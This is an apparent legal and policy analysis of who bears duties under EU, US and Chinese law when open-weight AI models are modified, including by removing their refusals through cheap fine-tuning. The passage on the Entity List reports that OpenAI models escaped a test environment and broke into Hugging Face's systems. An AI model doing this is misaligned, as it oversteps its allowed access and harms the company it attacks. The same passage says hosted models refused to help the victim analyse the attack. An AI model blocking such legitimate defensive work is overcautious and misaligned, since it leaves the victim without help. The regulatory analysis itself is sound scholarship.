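Removing a model's safeguards still arguably makes the modifier a provider. The threshold is only indicative, the guidelines call for a case-by-case assessment, and the underlying test lists systemic risk separately from capabilities. That separate listing suggests that a change could raise the risk without making the model more capable, as removing its refusals does. When OpenAI trained its own model to refuse almost nothing, the model kept its abilities.

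But the Act defines systemic risk as specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The 70-billion-weight model may have no systemic risk in this sense, which would leave none for a modifier to increase. Under the guidelines, a provider also cannot escape the systemic-risk category by pointing to its safeguards, because the European Commission considers that the model still poses the risk and the safeguards merely manage it. If adding safeguards does not change a model's systemic risk for this purpose, it is hard to see why removing them should.

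The European Commission's *General FAQ* also points towards a narrow reading. It states that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", which it defines as modifications above the one-third threshold. In April 2025, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model providers, assumed that no downstream modification was yet changing systemic risk significantly.

The argument for including the removal of safeguards is therefore possible but weak, except perhaps for the most advanced models. The guidelines do not bind the EU's Court of Justice, which makes the final decision on what the law means. Under a wider reading, a company like the Californian start-up that sells a version of GLM-5.3 without many of its safeguards would have to notify the Commission, test the model and report serious incidents, if it offered that version in Europe and the original had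 systemic risk. A wider reading would affect hobbyists much less, because someone who uploads an altered model for fun may not be engaged in a commercial activity, in which case they have not put the model on the market.

### What open-source providers are spared

A provider of a general-purpose model normally has to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give documentation to companies that build on the model, and appoint an EU representative if it is based outside the EU. It must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. The Act exempts open-source providers from the documentation and representative requirements. They still need the copyright policy and the summary, because publishing a model's weights reveals little about its training data.

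A downloadable model qualifies for the open-source exemption only if its weights, architecture and instructions for use are public and its licence lets anyone obtain, use, change and pass on the model. The European Commission rules out licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, and those that require large companies to seek separate permission. Meta's Llama licences have required this of companies with more than 700 million monthly users. The provider also may not charge for access. A model available only on the provider's own website, with advertisements, would fail this condition.

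A provider can take two kinds of safety precaution without losing the exemption. It may check who is downloading the model, as long as it does not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. It may also forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restriction is proportionate.

The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Commission can designate others for their capabilities or impact. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the threshold, which it may know before training starts. It must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. An estimated 11 companies worldwide had models above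 the threshold in April 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

OpenAI's larger open-weight model, at roughly 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would fall below the compute threshold unless other work that the law counts, such as generating private training data, raised the total enough to reach it. The 70-billion-weight model in the worked example is also below the threshold. If its licence qualifies as open source, its developer's remaining duties concern copyright and training data, not whether the model's refusals survive its release.

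### What must the original provider foresee?

The original provider of a model with systemic risk has to consider what other people may do to it. The duty to assess and reduce risks lasts for the model's whole life cycle, which in the European Commission's view includes its use by others. The Commission's guidelines justify the one-third threshold partly by arguing that a provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change the risk. They do not directly address smaller modifications, but the natural conclusion is that the original provider must still consider them. These would include removing refusals by fine-tuning, which is a small modification and easy to foresee.

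The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which providers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, supports this reading. Providers that follow the Code should use safety measures that can withstand adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks. A provider that plans to publish its weights would therefore have to do most of its safety work before release, for example by filtering the training data or running a worst-case test like OpenAI's.

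The Act does not forbid a provider to publish a model with systemic risk. The AI Office regards theft of the weights from the provider's servers as a serious incident that the provider must report, even though the provider may give the same weights to everybody as a product release.

### The four copies under the Act

The table applies these rules to the four copies of one model. It assumes that the developer is a company that has released the model in the EU.

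| Copy | Provider of the model | Provider of a system | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, on the developer's servers | The developer | The developer for its own chat service; another firm for a product it builds through the API | A business that uses the service or product |
| B, rented out by a cloud company | The developer | The cloud company's customer, if it builds a product; the cloud company, if it offers a finished service under its own name | A business that uses the product or service |
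| C, fine-tuned and sold in a product | The developer | The small firm | The businesses that buy the product |
| D, on a private computer without refusals | The developer | Probably nobody | Nobody, if the use is personal |

The Act covers copy A most fully. It gives each company a role, and the AI Office supervises the model and the system when the developer supplies both.

The developer was the first to put copy B's weights on the market, so the cloud company did not become the model's provider by renting them out. If the cloud company supplies only the bare model, it may have no role under the Act, even though only it can see the traffic and stop it.

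The small firm behind copy C is responsible for its product but is far from qualifying as the model's provider. If the product is high-risk, the firm will have to test it and document the results once the high-risk rules apply. Otherwise, the AI Act does not require the firm to check whether fine-tuning has weakened the model's refusals. The firm may also have less information than a closed model's customer, because the open-source exemption excuses the developer from preparing documentation for companies that build on the model. The developer must still publish basic information about the model's capabilities and limitations.

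With copy D, the repository is not a distributor. The two strangers who altered and compressed the model used far too little computation to become its providers, and may not have acted commercially. The owner uses the copy privately. The owner could arguably be the provider of a home-made system, because "putting into service" includes a person's own use, but the definition of a provider also requires a name or trademark, and few of the Act's rules would apply anyway. Only the developer clearly has duties. If the model is open source and has no systemic risk, those duties do not cover what happened to the refusals.

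A reasonable defence of this gap is that the AI Act is largely a law about products, and product law rarely regulates what people do in private with something they already have. If the owner of copy D defrauds or threatens somebody, criminal law still applies. The defence is less convincing for the strangers, who supplied the altered model to the public and may have thousands of users. Commercial suppliers of physical goods usually have duties when they alter a product and pass it on, whereas the Act makes these modifiers' duties depend on a test that almost none of them could meet.

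### Proposals for a different test

Meyers and colleagues criticise the Act for assuming a mostly straight line from model to system to deployer. In practice, developers build models on the output of other models, and one product may combine several models and services. They also doubt that training computation is a good measure of risk, since distillation, which means training one model to imitate another, can give a small model much of a larger one's ability. The Commission's method does not count the computation that went into the imitated model. They add that the Act barely addresses the cloud companies and repositories that host large numbers of models, though these hosts could be important for monitoring risks and passing on information.

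The paper also identifies a gap in incident reporting. Providers of models without systemic risk have no duty to monitor those models after release. These providers and the businesses further along the chain do not have to tell each other about serious incidents. If the pharmacy's medicines assistant is not a high-risk system, these rules do not ensure that the developer hears about the patient with the bleeding.

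Meyers and colleagues want the law to adopt "value-chain neutrality", meaning it should not favour one arrangement of companies over another without good reason. One party could still have the main responsibility before release, but afterwards every party would have to share the information that others need to deal with an incident. Amazon and Microsoft, which sell access to other companies' models, supported the project, although a bigger role for hosting platforms would add to their duties. The proposal would help most where the parties are businesses that can find one another, as with copies A to C.

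In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg propose a hybrid test for modifications. It keeps a computing threshold and adds "consequence scanning", a structured attempt to work out whether a change introduces a new risk or worsens an existing one. They combine this with failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method in which a company lists the ways its product could fail and ranks each by how severe it would be, how often it would happen and how easily somebody would notice it.

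In one of their examples, a company fine-tunes a chatbot to give advice, but its training data leaves out the warning signs that a person may be suicidal. The chatbot then gives harmful advice to someone in distress. The fine-tuning might take too little computation to meet the Commission's threshold. Consequence scanning ought to alert the company to this risk, because the company knows that people will bring the chatbot their personal troubles.

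Hacker and Holweg would also divide testing between the original developer, who would test the base model under standard conditions, and the modifier, who would test its own version in the setting where people will use it. If somebody keeps a copy of the base model, an investigator can give both versions the same input and check whether the base model already had the fault. Hacker and Holweg also propose a database of models and modifications, simpler procedures for small companies, and a matching definition of "substantial modification" in EU product liability law.

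The hybrid test fits the danger better than a computing threshold alone, because removing a model's refusals would almost certainly count as making a risk worse, however little computation it took. But its result is less certain. A small firm can work out in a minute that it has used a tiny fraction of the original computation, but it could spend weeks considering the consequences of its changes and still disagree with a regulator. The test also relies on the modifier to carry it out. The firm behind copy C would probably do so, and its customers could use a database to see what it had changed. The pseudonymous uploader in copy D's history would legally be a provider, but the authorities would still have to identify them.

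### What changed in 2026

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that amends the AI Act, took effect in late July 2026. It did not change the main roles, but it postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Those duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in fields such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products that other EU safety laws cover. Until then, many of the Article 25 rules described above have little practical effect, because a company that becomes the provider of a high-risk system takes on duties that do not yet apply.

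The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when these powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

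The Commission can also require a provider to withdraw or recall a model. For AI systems, the Act defines withdrawal as stopping further supply, and recall as getting the system back or disabling it. A developer that has published its weights can withdraw the model by taking down its own download page, but it cannot recall copies that others have already downloaded.

Providers that released general-purpose models before 2 August 2025 have longer to comply, until 2 August 2027. This later deadline covers Qwen2 and Gemma 2, two of the families that SentinelLABS found most often on unsupervised machines. National authorities, which enforce most of the rules on systems and deployers, are behind schedule. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would act as their point of contact.

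### A ban aimed at a use

The Omnibus also added a ban that works differently from the rules on models. Since 2 December 2026, it has prohibited AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of identifiable people without their explicit consent (European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026)). It mainly targets "nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. In July 2026, a European watchdog found that seven of nine leading image tools on Hugging Face would digitally undress a woman on request, according to Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*.

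The ban does not depend on how much computation anyone used. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes its conditions. A provider breaks the rule if it puts on the market a system whose intended purpose is to make such material, or one that can foreseeably and repeatedly make it "without requiring significant technical modification" and lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks the rule only if it uses a system for the purpose of making such material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small and medium-sized companies, whichever is lower).

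Open-source systems are not exempt. The recitals in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) list safeguards that a provider might use, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its output. A provider that keeps control of its system, for instance by offering it through a website, may also have to monitor misuse. If people get around the safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the system, and the recitals mention open-source release as a factor. This is realistic, but the law may therefore expect less of a developer that has given up control.

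The phrase about significant technical modification will probably cause the most argument over open weights. If a developer publishes an image generator with sound safeguards and someone else has to retrain it to produce fake nudes, the developer may have done enough. But retraining can be quick and cheap, and some tools need only a change of settings. The law could measure a modification by the effort it takes or by its effect, and the one-third threshold raises much the same problem. It is also open to dispute whether a file of weights alone is a "system" under the ban. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

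A rule about a particular use of AI can cover parties that the rules on models do not. Someone who fine-tunes an image model to undress people and sells it as an app is the provider of a prohibited system, however little fine-tuning was involved. The ban does not cover private users, because the exclusion for personal, non-professional use also applies here. A teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate on a home computer is therefore not a deployer. National criminal law may cover the act, and a separate 2024 EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise sharing such images without consent where this is likely to cause serious harm.

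## How do the United States and China regulate models that anyone can download?

The United States has no federal equivalent of the EU's AI Act. Several states have passed laws regulating developers of the most powerful models, Congress is considering stronger ones, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law against two models. China regulates AI mainly as a service to the public, and in October 2026 it proposed export controls on the technology itself. No AI law now in force in either country clearly holds a developer responsible for what others do to its published weights, though California came close to passing one in 2024.

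### Derivatives under SB 1047

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost more than $100 million. Before releasing one, the developer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent it from causing or materially enabling a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The same duty extended to the model's derivatives, which included unmodified copies, altered copies, copies combined with other software, and copies fine-tuned up to a limit.

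Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model and become its developer. Removing a model's refusals takes far less computation. Retraining a model with a trillion weights on 300 million tokens takes about 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP (6 × weights × tokens), roughly 1/17,000 of the limit.

The European Commission's computing threshold usually leaves nobody responsible for small modifications, unless the original model has systemic risk. SB 1047 would have required the original developer to consider in advance what a stranger could do on a small budget. For the largest models, a company that a court could find would therefore have had a duty concerning copy D.

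But the company would have had little power over downloaded copies. SB 1047 partly allowed for this by requiring a developer to be able to fully shut down only the copies it controlled, and to take reasonable care rather than guarantee safety. Even so, hostile fine-tuning soon defeats safeguards added after training, so a developer whose model could help cause a catastrophe might have had no adequate precaution except filtering the training data or withholding the weights.

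Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, for reasons that had little to do with derivatives. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) quotes his veto message in its analysis of the bill that followed. Newsom agreed that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", but wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. He then convened a group of experts to advise on the rules.

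### The laws that followed

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has applied since January 2026. It also covers models trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP, but it has no duty of care covering derivatives. Developers above the threshold must publish a report when they release a new model. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the law.

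New York's RAISE Act went through a similar change. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned large developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after negotiating amendments that removed the ban and brought the rest close to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, with fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois also has a law on frontier models, SB 315. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state laws up to June 2026, finds that the most demanding bills failed and that those close to existing industry practice passed.

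SB 53 does not exempt open-weight models. Its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to modify or copy, so a developer that publishes weights also has to publish the report. The law requires much less after the release. The framework has to cover security only for unreleased weights, because weights that anyone can download cannot be stolen. Unauthorised modification of the weights counts as an incident if it leads to death or injury, but a permissive licence authorises everybody to modify them. Removing the refusals from such a model therefore seems not to be an incident in itself, although a resulting catastrophe would be.

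Many downloadable models also fall below SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Training OpenAI's larger open-weight model took about 1/27 of that amount. A developer would have to train a model with 70 billion weights on about 238 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, sixteen times as many as in the earlier example.

### An operating system without an operator

California has already had to correct its Digital Age Assurance Act of 2025, which assumed a central provider (Slater, 2026, *Supporting Openness & Safety*). The act is about operating systems, the software that runs a phone or computer, but it raised the same problem as open weights.

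The Act requires the provider of an operating system to ask for the user's age or birth date when the user sets up an account, and then to make the user's age range available to apps. Apple and Microsoft can do this because each maintains its own system, knows its customers and can send them updates. But volunteers, non-profits and small companies publish many versions of Linux, some of which have no central accounts, and anyone may copy a version, change it and pass it on. The Act also seemed to make people responsible if they had only contributed code that somebody else put into an operating system.

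After open-source developers objected, legislators wrote new definitions into a second bill, AB 1856. These limit the rules to complete consumer products, not their components. The definition of "operating system provider" also excludes anyone who distributes the software under terms that let recipients "copy, redistribute, and modify" it. Colorado took a similar approach. Slater concludes that a party's duties should reflect what it knows and controls.

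This exemption is sensible for age checks, since most people use systems from a few large companies that remain covered. It would be harder to defend for AI safeguards, because it depends on the licence, and one of the world's richest companies could qualify by publishing its model under permissive terms. There might then be nobody further along the chain to take over the duty. A business that sells a product built on the model could do so, but the owner of copy D would not. The EU addresses the first problem by denying its open-source exemption to models with systemic risk.

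### What Congress is considering

At the start of 2026, the United States had little binding federal law on frontier models. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), President Trump signed an order around the start of June setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. Days later, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft bill that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. In July they introduced the core of that bill as the FRONTIER Act.

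In September, Reuters reported the terms of another proposal, a bill that three senators negotiated (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In October, Politico published a draft that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In early December, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares these two proposals with a revised FRONTIER Act.

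| Proposal | Who would test models | Who could stop one | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Licensed independent organisations, for the largest developers | The Secretary of Commerce, if catastrophic risk is imminent | Overrides state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports; the December revision leaves stronger state laws alone |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Undecided in September | The federal government, subject to challenge in court | Overrides state AI laws |
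| Anthropic's draft | Independent evaluators who register with the Commerce Department | A federal court, if the department asks it to | Overrides state rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Secretary of Commerce | Leaves stronger state laws alone |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | The federal regulator, by refusing approval before release | Leaves stronger state laws alone |

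The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers open weights through its definitions. As in California, making a model available for others to modify or copy counts as deploying it. The bill also gives releasing a model's weights as an example of a "substantial modification", a significant change in how the developer supplies a model, which calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A company that already offered a model through an API could not rely on its old assessment when it published the weights. Regulators would have 180 days after enactment to set detailed criteria.

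The bill is less clear about people who modify a model. Its threshold is again 10²⁶ operations, including the original training and any fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". If a small firm fine-tunes a downloaded model that is already above the threshold, the combined total would make the result a frontier model. The firm would then have to produce transparency and incident reports, because the lowest tier of duties has no minimum revenue. But the bill defines a frontier developer as an entity that itself trained a model, or started the training, with that much computing power. The firm supplied only a small fraction of it, so it is probably not covered. SB 53 is unclear in the same way because its wording is nearly the same.

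The July text also would not make the original developer responsible for small modifications as plainly as SB 1047, which explicitly named derivatives. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk from the developer's own "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model. Since publishing weights is deployment, a regulator could argue that the removal of refusals is a foreseeable result and that the developer has to assess it, but the text does not state this explicitly.

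Under the bill, information that a model provides does not count towards catastrophic risk if the public can already get it from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer defending a release could therefore point to a textbook, but not to a rival's downloadable model. That would weaken comparisons with other models, like the one OpenAI made before it published its weights in 2025.

Incident reports would come sooner and cover more events. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the June draft, unlike the state laws, did not require actual harm before an event counted as a critical safety incident. The FRONTIER Act still requires no actual harm when the event is an unauthorised change to weights or "loss of control" of a model. The Canary Institute's commentary, *Congress moves at tech pace*, interprets "loss of control" as covering a model that breaks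 out of a test environment, and recommends that Congress define the term. It probably does not cover an ordinary release of weights, because the developer gives up control on purpose.

The emergency power has a similar limit. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use for 45 days, and then for 90 more days under a final order, and violations would carry fines of up to $10 million a day. Like a recall under the EU's AI Act, such an order would not affect copies already on other people's computers.

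A draft statute by Dean W. Ball, who became head of strategic futures at OpenAI, is more precise. It defines a model's "distribution mode" and distinguishes between downloadable weights, a full open-source release, hosted use and supply on a device. Congress could attach different duties to each mode.

### Duties of care and liability for modified versions

The Senate negotiators' bill would instead require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. That duty might cover how easily strangers can remove a model's safeguards, since this depends partly on design. Whether it did would depend on the bill's wording, and the negotiators had published no text when Stan wrote in September.

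Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department could stop a model only by persuading a federal court that it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of a catastrophe, and no other agency could suspend it, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) criticises the draft because the court would have to weigh the harm that an order would do to the developer, users and public, but would not have to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. Anthropic promised to revise the part about state laws. Neither account mentions a special rule for open weights, but a slow procedure matters more for open-weight models than for hosted ones because people can download a model thousands of times while a court considers whether to block it.

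The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them. Critics of testing open-weight models object that bad actors will use a different version, with the safeguards removed. Tech Policy Press' *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* replies that people can strip safeguards from hosted models too, for example by fine-tuning them through the developer's service. Evaluators could also remove a model's refusals before testing it, as Wallace and colleagues did at OpenAI.

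One critic claims that the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for versions of their models that other people fine-tune. The public descriptions of the bill do not establish this. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) mentions civil penalties and emergency powers but no such liability. Hashim and colleagues describe an "ambitious liability regime" for unintended actions that developers' models take against third parties. This clearly fits an AI agent that breaks into another company's systems without being told to. It fits less well when a criminal retrains a model and tells it to attack somebody, because the user intended the action. A harder case falls between these two, where a firm fine-tunes a model for honest reasons and the new version does something nobody wanted. Whether the critic is right about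 that case depends on whether the law would still treat the new version as the original developer's model.

Most of the bill would take effect 18 months after enactment, but the Secretary of Commerce would get emergency powers almost at once. The bill is still a draft, and its sponsors are asking for comments. Targeted News Service dates the draft's release to 2 December 2026.

### An order that worked because the models were hosted

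The federal government has acted against individual models without waiting for Congress. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

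The order covered foreigners inside the United States because American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign person as an export even if nothing crosses a border. Whether using a hosted model counts as an export is debatable, since the customer receives answers, not the weights. But the order took effect regardless of whether the legal theory was sound, because one company ran both models and could turn them off.

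If Anthropic had published the weights of Fable 5 on 1 June, the same order would have achieved much less, because it would not have reached copies that people in other countries had downloaded during those eleven days. If one of those people had given the file to a neighbour, Anthropic would not have exported anything, so the Commerce Department would have had no licence to refuse. The department could in theory have forbidden every holder to pass the weights on, but it would first have had to find them.

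US export rules also generally exclude technology and software that anyone can obtain without restriction, so the government would have to act before publication to control open weights. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. The rule excluded published weights, and in May the department announced that it was abandoning the rule.

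### Are weights speech?

Requiring a licence to publish model weights would raise a constitutional question, because the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech, and courts are most suspicious of restrictions that apply before anyone has spoken. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections either way.

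The closest precedents concern computer code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The next year, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court agreed that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The court reasoned that the government could restrict what the program did, even though this incidentally limited expression.

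Weights are further from ordinary speech than source code is. Programmers write code that other programmers can read, whereas training produces the weights, and hardly anyone can learn an idea by looking at them. But researchers also publish weights so that colleagues can examine and build on their work, much as they publish data. A court that followed *Corley* could accept that publishing weights is partly expressive and still uphold a narrow restriction on dangerous capabilities. It would be less likely to uphold a ban on all open-weight models, because the ban would cover many harmless ones.

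If weights are speech, a licensing system needs the safeguards that the Supreme Court set out in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that approved films. The censor must decide quickly, a court must be able to review the decision promptly, and the censor must prove that the film is unprotected. The emergency power in the FRONTIER Act has some of these safeguards, including a fast hearing at which the government has the burden of proof. Building them into a licensing law from the start would reduce the risk that a court strikes the law down years later, when the models have long been in circulation.

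The Supreme Court has held that foreign organisations abroad have no First Amendment rights of their own. But in 1965 it struck down a law that required Americans to ask the post office to deliver communist propaganda from overseas, because the law burdened their right to receive it. An American who wants to download a Chinese model could make a similar argument.

### Chinese models in American products

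US officials' concern about open weights is largely about China. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a White House official accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of copying American models through large-scale distillation. The Treasury Secretary said that sanctions and the Entity List were possible responses. Nvidia organised an open letter against broad limits on open-weight models. *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Google signed the letter days after it came out, but Anthropic, which has released no open-weight models, did not.

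The Entity List restricts what companies may export to a listed firm, but it does not by itself stop Americans from downloading what that firm publishes. The Chinese developer Z.ai had been on the list since January 2025, under its former name Zhipu, when Hugging Face used its GLM 5.2 model to investigate an attack in July 2026. OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading hosted models, but safeguards blocked the work because the providers could not tell a victim from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM 5.2 on the company's own hardware and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours.

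The Republican chairs of two House committees addressed this dependence in a report on 20 November 2026. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), they found that both start-ups and large companies are adopting Chinese models, which are cheap, effective and easy to customise. Their examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs call this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models as an alternative.

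These recommendations are not law, but they would put the duty on federal contractors, which the government can identify and which could lose their contracts. A contractor's records should show which model it uses. Checking could still be difficult, because a contractor might buy a product that its supplier had built on a renamed variant of Alibaba's Qwen. The rule would also not cover private users.

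### China's rules for services and exports

China's main rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures of August 2023, apply to those who provide a service to the public in mainland China, including through an API. Providers are responsible for the generated content as if they had produced it themselves. If they find illegal content, they must stop generating it, correct the model and report to the authorities. They must also warn, restrict or suspend users who break the law. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must pass a security assessment and file details of the algorithm with the authorities.

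The Measures exclude organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the Chinese public. Uploading weights is therefore not clearly a regulated service, but offering a public chatbot that runs on them is. Chinese law gives the service provider many of the duties a nuclear operator would have, and ensures that the authorities know who the provider is. A February 2024 technical document on the Measures also told providers who built on somebody else's model to use one already on file. The authorities could use this to influence which open-weight models appeared in public services without policing downloads.

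Until recently, the Chinese government encouraged open releases. Z.ai's director of product said in late 2025 that openness was necessary for people abroad to accept its models. Uren expected the government's policy to become harder to maintain as models became more dangerous, because the government would not want anyone to be able to remove a powerful model's safeguards.

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not foreigners' access to them through websites, apps or APIs. The draft also exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers a simplified licence for open-source exports. The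 ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

The American order of June 2026 and the Chinese draft define an export in almost opposite ways. The Commerce Department treated access to a hosted model as an export, even though Anthropic kept the weights. The Chinese draft does not restrict hosted access and focuses on technology that leaves the company's possession, so its definition corresponds more closely to what a developer can no longer control.

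The exemption for public technology is an acknowledgement that a government cannot recall weights. If the final rules keep it, the important decision will come before a new model's first release, when the developer may need the simplified licence. Strict licensing requirements could slow the supply of Chinese open-weight models abroad, including to the American companies in the House report, while routine approval would mainly give the ministry advance notice of who was publishing which model.

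### The four copies in America and China

The table applies the AI rules in force in early December 2026 to a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP by a developer with revenue above $500 million. The duties under SB 53 do not apply to a smaller model.

| Copy | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| A, on the developer's servers | The developer has duties under SB 53, and the Commerce Department may require an export licence | The developer is a service provider if it serves the Chinese public |
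| B, rented out by a cloud company | The developer had to publish a report on release; the cloud company has no duties under SB 53 | Whoever offers the model to the public is a service provider, whether the cloud company or its customer |
| C, fine-tuned and sold in a product | The small firm is almost certainly not a frontier developer; consumer protection law applies to its product | The firm is a service provider if the public uses its product |
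| D, on a private computer without refusals | Nobody has AI-specific duties over the copy | The rules do not apply, because nobody is offering a service |

New York's law will add duties for the developer in January 2027, but not for the cloud company, the small firm or the owner of copy D. For copies B and C, the Chinese rules go further than the American ones because they apply to whoever runs the service, regardless of how much computation that party used. They therefore cover the small firm even though it only fine-tuned somebody else's model. The Chinese rules also help the state control political speech, so they are a better example of who can be given duties than of what those duties should be.

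In both countries, as in Europe, ordinary criminal law still applies to the owner of copy D. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 also makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including realistic fakes made with AI. Unlike the EU's ban, it has no exception for personal use, so it can apply to a teenager who posts a fake nude of a classmate. It covers publishing the picture but not downloading or altering the model that made it.

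## Who is liable when a modified model causes harm?

A criminal court can punish the owner of copy D, but a victim who wants compensation usually has to bring a civil claim. The claim requires evidence, a legal basis for liability, and a defendant who can be found and can afford to pay. Two hypothetical injuries show what can make such claims difficult.

The small heating firm behind copy C fine-tuned the model on boiler manuals and sells the result to landlords as a repair assistant. The original model refused to explain how to bypass a boiler's safety cut-out, but the fine-tuning weakened that refusal and nobody noticed. A landlord follows the assistant's instructions, and carbon monoxide poisons a tenant.

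The owner of copy D uses it to write malicious software. The software empties a retired couple's bank account and wipes their computer, which held the only copies of their family photographs.

### What the victims would have to prove

The victims can try to claim for negligence or product liability. Under the English law of negligence, according to Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*, the defendant must have owed the victim a duty of care, fallen below the required standard and so caused foreseeable harm. Product liability is strict, so the victim must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but does not have to prove carelessness.

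| What the victim must show | The tenant (copy C) | The couple (copy D) |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care, in negligence | Easy against the firm, harder against the developer | Easy against the criminal, doubtful against anyone else |
| Carelessness, in negligence | The firm did not retest the refusals | The developer may have done what other developers do |
| Defect, in product liability | An assistant that gives lethal advice is probably defective | The model followed its owner's instructions |
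| Causation | The landlord also made a choice, and the fault may lie in the original weights or in the fine-tuning | A deliberate crime comes between the developer and the harm |
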